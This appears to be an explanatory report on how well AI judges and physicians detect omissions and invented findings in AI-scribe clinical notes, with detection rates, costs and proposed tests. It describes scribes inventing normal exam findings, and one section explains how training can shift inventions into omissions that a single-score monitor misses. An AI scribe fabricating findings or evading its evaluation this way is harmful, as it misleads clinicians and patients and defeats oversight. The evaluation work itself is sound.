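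How the software combines the judge's answers also affects how many omissions it catches. A note has about 38 facts to check, so one missing fact hardly changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%. Setting a threshold on that average caught 7.6% of the omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Using the same answers to flag any missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

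The second method came from software that repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt after reviewing the judge's mistakes. The winning prompt had the judge list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It worked poorly at first because the researchers allowed the judge only a short answer, with no reasoning. When they let the judge reason, the same prompt made it the best detector in the study.

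| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a reviewer receives | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation | A score below 10 |

Both methods miss most omissions. The single prompt catches more, but the clinician can't tell from its score what to look for. The pipeline can direct the clinician to check whether the note mentions the clindamycin allergy.

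The pipeline may have an unfair advantage because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts. They offer several pieces of evidence against this, including that a separate fact-checking method with different prompts had similar scores on removed facts. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. The physician didn't know which verdict was which, but was an author of the study.

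Checking for missing facts doesn't reveal invented ones. An unsupported "abdomen soft" doesn't remove any fact from the note, so the share of facts covered stays the same. When the pipeline ranked notes by that share, it scored only 66% on added and altered content, while the single prompt scored 98%. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a second judge to look for inventions.

The detection rates also changed on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error. At its original setting, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions, because the census used a strict standard for verifying errors. With a lower threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions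 and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own scribe's notes.

The pipeline's explanations were more reliable. For 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it listed a missing fact that matched one verified in the census, although the researchers matched the facts by word overlap, not by hand.

### A fact that survives under another heading

Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the same fact appears elsewhere in the note, such as when a draft mentions the red tonsils in the assessment but not in the examination section.

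The benchmark's main test set has 57 omissions of this kind. The pipeline caught none of them, and the single prompt caught four (7%), which is about how often it flagged clean notes.

In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading. Someone who reads the whole note can often find it, so the note is arguably good enough, but a colleague who turned to the examination section to see what the doctor found would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this. It would suit examination findings, because a template already determines where each one belongs.

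### What this means for training a scribe to leave blanks

Training against invention could make a scribe look better than it is, though this is an inference from the judges' results. Suppose a scribe writes 100 notes, 40 of which contain one error each. Training turns most of the inventions into omissions, and the vendor monitors the notes with the judge that gives a single score covering both support and omissions. That judge flagged 58.7% of the benchmark notes with added or altered content, 4.7% of those with an omission and 5.7% of the clean ones.

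| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an invention | 30 | 10 |
| Notes with an omission | 10 | 30 |
| Inventions flagged | 17.6 | 5.9 |
| Omissions flagged | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Clean notes flagged | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Total flagged | 21.5 | 10.7 |

The number of flags halves, although 40 notes still contain an error. A vendor who tracked only flags would conclude that training had worked. The vendor needs separate invention and omission rates, with the omission rate based on a list of facts from the transcript.

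Marked blanks might reduce this problem. If a scribe writes "Lungs: not documented" instead of silently dropping a spoken lung result, the judge can check that entry against the transcript and discover that it is wrong. Fox and colleagues point out that an evaluator can't use the markers from AbsenceBench, because nobody knows in advance where the omissions are. A scribe that marks its own blanks would supply some of those markers, but only for fields in the template, not for a symptom it left out of the history.

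To confirm that a note's abdominal examination was invented, a judge has to search the whole transcript and find no sign of it. Like finding an omission, this means checking for something absent, but it is probably easier because the judge knows from the note what to search for. The judges' high scores on added content suggest that they can often do this, but those scores also cover errors such as an altered dose, which contradicts something in the transcript. A default "abdomen soft" usually contradicts nothing, and a judge may excuse it as a standard phrase, as the panel in the census may have done.

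A list of facts can help a judge notice an invented finding if it includes what did not happen. Under the benchmark's instructions, the model that writes the fact lists should record when a remote consultation had no examination. The judge can then compare an invented finding with a definite statement that nobody examined the patient. The transcripts of most in-person visits can't support such a statement.

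### What physicians catch

Unlike the AI judges, physicians seem to catch omissions and factual errors at similar rates. Joshua Biro, who led the audit of scripted visits, also led a 2025 study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients with planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

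The task differed from reviewing a scribe's note. The physicians were checking messages without the source document beside them. A doctor reviewing a note on their own patient can also draw on memory of the visit.

Other studies found higher detection rates on different tasks. Fox and colleagues cite work by Suhana Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In a study by Hui Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, averaging 61.8%. A missing word can be easier to notice because the sentence around it may no longer make sense.

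Clinicians' corrections can also remove most errors of some kinds. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that corrections cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word may look odd on the page, but an invented normal finding usually doesn't. The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to identify. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

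### How much of a draft clinicians change

Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes from the University of California, Davis, trial. Physicians left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. Editing varied widely between physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

A physician may read a draft and leave it unedited because it needs no changes, or edit it heavily without checking the facts. The physicians reported no problems in 68% of the 356 drafts they formally assessed, yet they left only about 15% of notes unedited. The two samples differ, but many of the edits were probably for style or to add information.

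The percentage of words changed is also a poor measure of whether physicians correct invented findings. Changing "abdomen soft" to "abdomen not examined" replaces one word and adds another, a change of 0.5% in a 400-word note. A physician who corrected the only invented examination would appear to have edited much less than one who rewrote the history in a preferred style. To measure review properly, a hospital would have to compare the draft and the signed note field by field.

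Clinicians also vary in how often they report finding and correcting errors. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Among those users, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. About 41% corrected nearly all of the scribe's notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

A low correction rate could mean that the scribe was accurate or that the doctor read quickly, and the survey can't distinguish the two. The survey also relies on doctors' memories and can include only errors they noticed. One respondent complained that the scribe "makes every consult look the same", which made reviewing the notes less meaningful. If every note lists the same normal examination, there is little to alert a doctor to a note that records an examination that didn't happen.

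### Whether a marked blank is easier to catch

Clinicians will probably handle a marked blank better than an invented normal finding, because the blank shows them which entry to check. Software can also highlight or count the remaining blanks.

None of the reviewer studies above compared the two on clinicians. The closest evidence is from AbsenceBench, where models found more of the gaps when the researchers marked each one. That benchmark didn't test people, and it measured only whether gaps were found, whereas a doctor who sees a marked blank still has to fill it truthfully.

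Doctors might not always notice an invented or omitted finding. If every note has a dozen blanks, they may start to ignore them or fill them all in with the usual normal findings. A doctor who changes an abdominal exam from "not documented" to "soft" out of habit produces the same false record as an AI scribe that invented the finding, and the signed note then looks as if someone had checked it.

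A hospital could test whether doctors notice invented or omitted findings by running simulated visits in which an observer records each examination. For each item not mentioned aloud, the scribe's draft would randomly list it as normal, mark it as blank or leave it out. The hospital would then compare the signed notes with the observer's record to count how many false findings remained and how many true ones the doctors restored. It would also time how long doctors took to review each kind of entry.
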